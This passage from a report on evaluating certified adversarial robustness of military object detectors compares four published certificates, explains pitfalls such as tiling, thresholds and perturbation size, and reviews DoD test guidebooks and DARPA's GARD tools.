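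- **Tiling.** Software may cut a 4,000 by 3,000 photograph into 35 tiles of 640 by 640. A failure probability of 0.001 per tile becomes up to 0.035 per photograph, and a patch that covers 1% of a tile covers only 0.03% of the photograph. A truck on the line between two tiles may have no certificate in either.
- **Thresholds.** Operators raise the score threshold to reduce false alarms, which can remove a vehicle that had a certificate at the old setting. Certified AP combines several thresholds, but a fielded detector uses one.
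- **Matching.** A tracker can drop or swap objects that the detector found correctly.
- **Unfamiliar scenes.** The certified share describes the test images. A detector certified on summer roads may have a very different share in snow.

### A sentence that states the claim

Most of these checks reduce to filling in one sentence:

*For [model and settings], [share] of [objects or pixels] in [number and source of images] keep [property] under every [change, with its measure, size and pixel scale], with [failure probability and its unit].*

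If the supplier can't fill a field, the evaluator has found the next question to ask. Here is the sentence for four published results, with pixel values from 0 to 1:

- **Smoothed detector**, from Chiang and colleagues: For YOLOv3 with a denoiser, smoothed over 2,000 copies at noise level 0.25 and a score threshold of 0.1, 15% of the objects in 5,000 COCO images keep a correctly labelled box with an IoU above 0.5 under every change of l2 size below 0.36, with 99.999% confidence in each bound.
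- **Segmenter**, from Fischer and colleagues: For HRNet trained on noisy images and smoothed over 100 copies at noise level 0.25, 88% of the pixels in 100 Cityscapes images have the correct label and either keep it or turn blank under every change of l2 size up to 0.17, with at most a 0.001 chance of any error per image.
- **Verified detector**, from Cohen and colleagues: For a six-layer network that outputs one box, 97% of the test boxes from 40 synthetic images of one airport keep an IoU of at least 0.5 under every change of up to 0.0004 per pixel value, with no sampling error.
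- **Patch defence**, from Xiang and colleagues: For YOLOR inside ObjectSeeker with 30 lines in each direction, 18% of the objects in about 5,000 Pascal VOC images keep a correctly labelled box that at least touches them under every square patch that covers 1% of the image, wherever it is, with no sampling error.

| System | Guarantee | Test conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed YOLOv3 | 15% of objects, l2 changes below 0.36 | Everyday photographs | 2,000 runs per image; AP with no attacker falls from 49% to 32% |
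| Smoothed HRNet | 88% of pixels, l2 changes up to 0.17 | Street scenes in daylight | 110 runs and 93 seconds per image; noise training lowers accuracy from 97% to 91% |
| Verified runway network | 97% of boxes, changes up to 0.0004 per value | Synthetic runways in clear weather, 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles away | One run in the field and an offline proof; works only for a small network with one box |
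| YOLOR with ObjectSeeker | 18% of objects, any single 1% patch | Everyday photographs | 121 runs per image; AP with no attacker falls from 94% to 93% |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems. The runway network has the highest percentage because its perturbation set is tiny, about a tenth of a grey level per value. ObjectSeeker has one of the lowest, but against an attack that an opponent could print and stick on a vehicle. None of the four tests used military images.

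### Official guidance and the GARD programme

In September 2025 the Pentagon's developmental test office, which oversees testing while a system is still in development, published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It followed the department's February guidebook on AI in general, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that the department sets its requirements in instructions and manuals and gives supporting detail in guidebooks.

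Two of the topics that Jordan and Sparrow list for the February guidebook, model visibility and synthetic data, directly affect certificates. Model visibility is how much of the model's workings the tester can see. An evaluator can repeat a bound propagation proof only if the contract provides the model's weights, whereas smoothing only requires running the model. The runway results depend entirely on synthetic data.

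The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as still emerging. Evaluators will therefore often have to work out for themselves which failures and perturbations matter, starting from how the system will be used.

The most relevant research programme is GARD, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for theory, algorithms and evaluation frameworks. GARD helped fund Chiang and colleagues' work on median smoothing, so it supported proofs as well as tests.

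DARPA's *GARD* criticises evaluations that rely on "simplistic measures that may not be relevant to security" and favours tests built around realistic scenarios. The programme released Armory, a platform for running such tests, and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences. Researchers can alter Armory's scenarios to see whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks (DARPA, 2021). The programme also released the APRICOT dataset, which supports tests of physical patches against detectors. A proof about digital pixel values doesn't replace these physical tests.

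Armory's detector tests count missed objects, invented objects and wrong labels separately. In one test on 25 images, a patch increased the share of missed objects only from 15% to 18%, but raised the number of invented objects per image from about 4 to 30. A certificate against disappearance could hold for every object in those images while the detector reported many vehicles that weren't there.

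DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024) reported that DARPA had transferred GARD technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. DOT&E, which oversees operational testing, also directs researchers to the GARD tools. These tools are an obvious place for an evaluator to start when a supplier has reported a certificate without attack results.

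### How much weight a narrow proof deserves

The best argument for a narrow proof is that it covers cases nobody has time to test. Ghalan and colleagues' calculation for one road covered every strength of a disturbance at 133 positions and took minutes on one graphics card. Testing every combination of ten strengths at each position would take $10^{133}$ drives. That number exaggerates the advantage, because fog doesn't usually change independently from one position to the next, and testing ten strengths of uniform fog would take only ten drives.

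Their more useful finding is that a steering network passed when checked only under the captured conditions, although its worst case lay at an intermediate strength. Tests on clear and foggy days, with nothing in between, could miss the same failure. The evidence comes from small networks on two simulated roads, and the blended images are only as realistic as the two images they combine.

A narrow figure can mislead in both directions. The smoothed YOLOv3 may be more robust than its certified AP of about 4% suggests, because a loose proof probably accounts for part of the low score. Chiang and colleagues themselves call such scores far below what real applications need, but a buyer who rejected the detector on the 4% alone might be rejecting a fairly robust system. Conversely, a reader who skips the perturbation size will take the runway network's 97% for a sign of general reliability.

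A contract that rewards a larger certified radius can also lead a buyer to choose a worse detector. Suppliers can increase the radius by adding more noise, which makes the detector find fewer vehicles in untampered video. The contract can limit this by first setting a minimum score on untampered video, then comparing certified scores only among systems that meet it, for the same type of failure and the same perturbation set.
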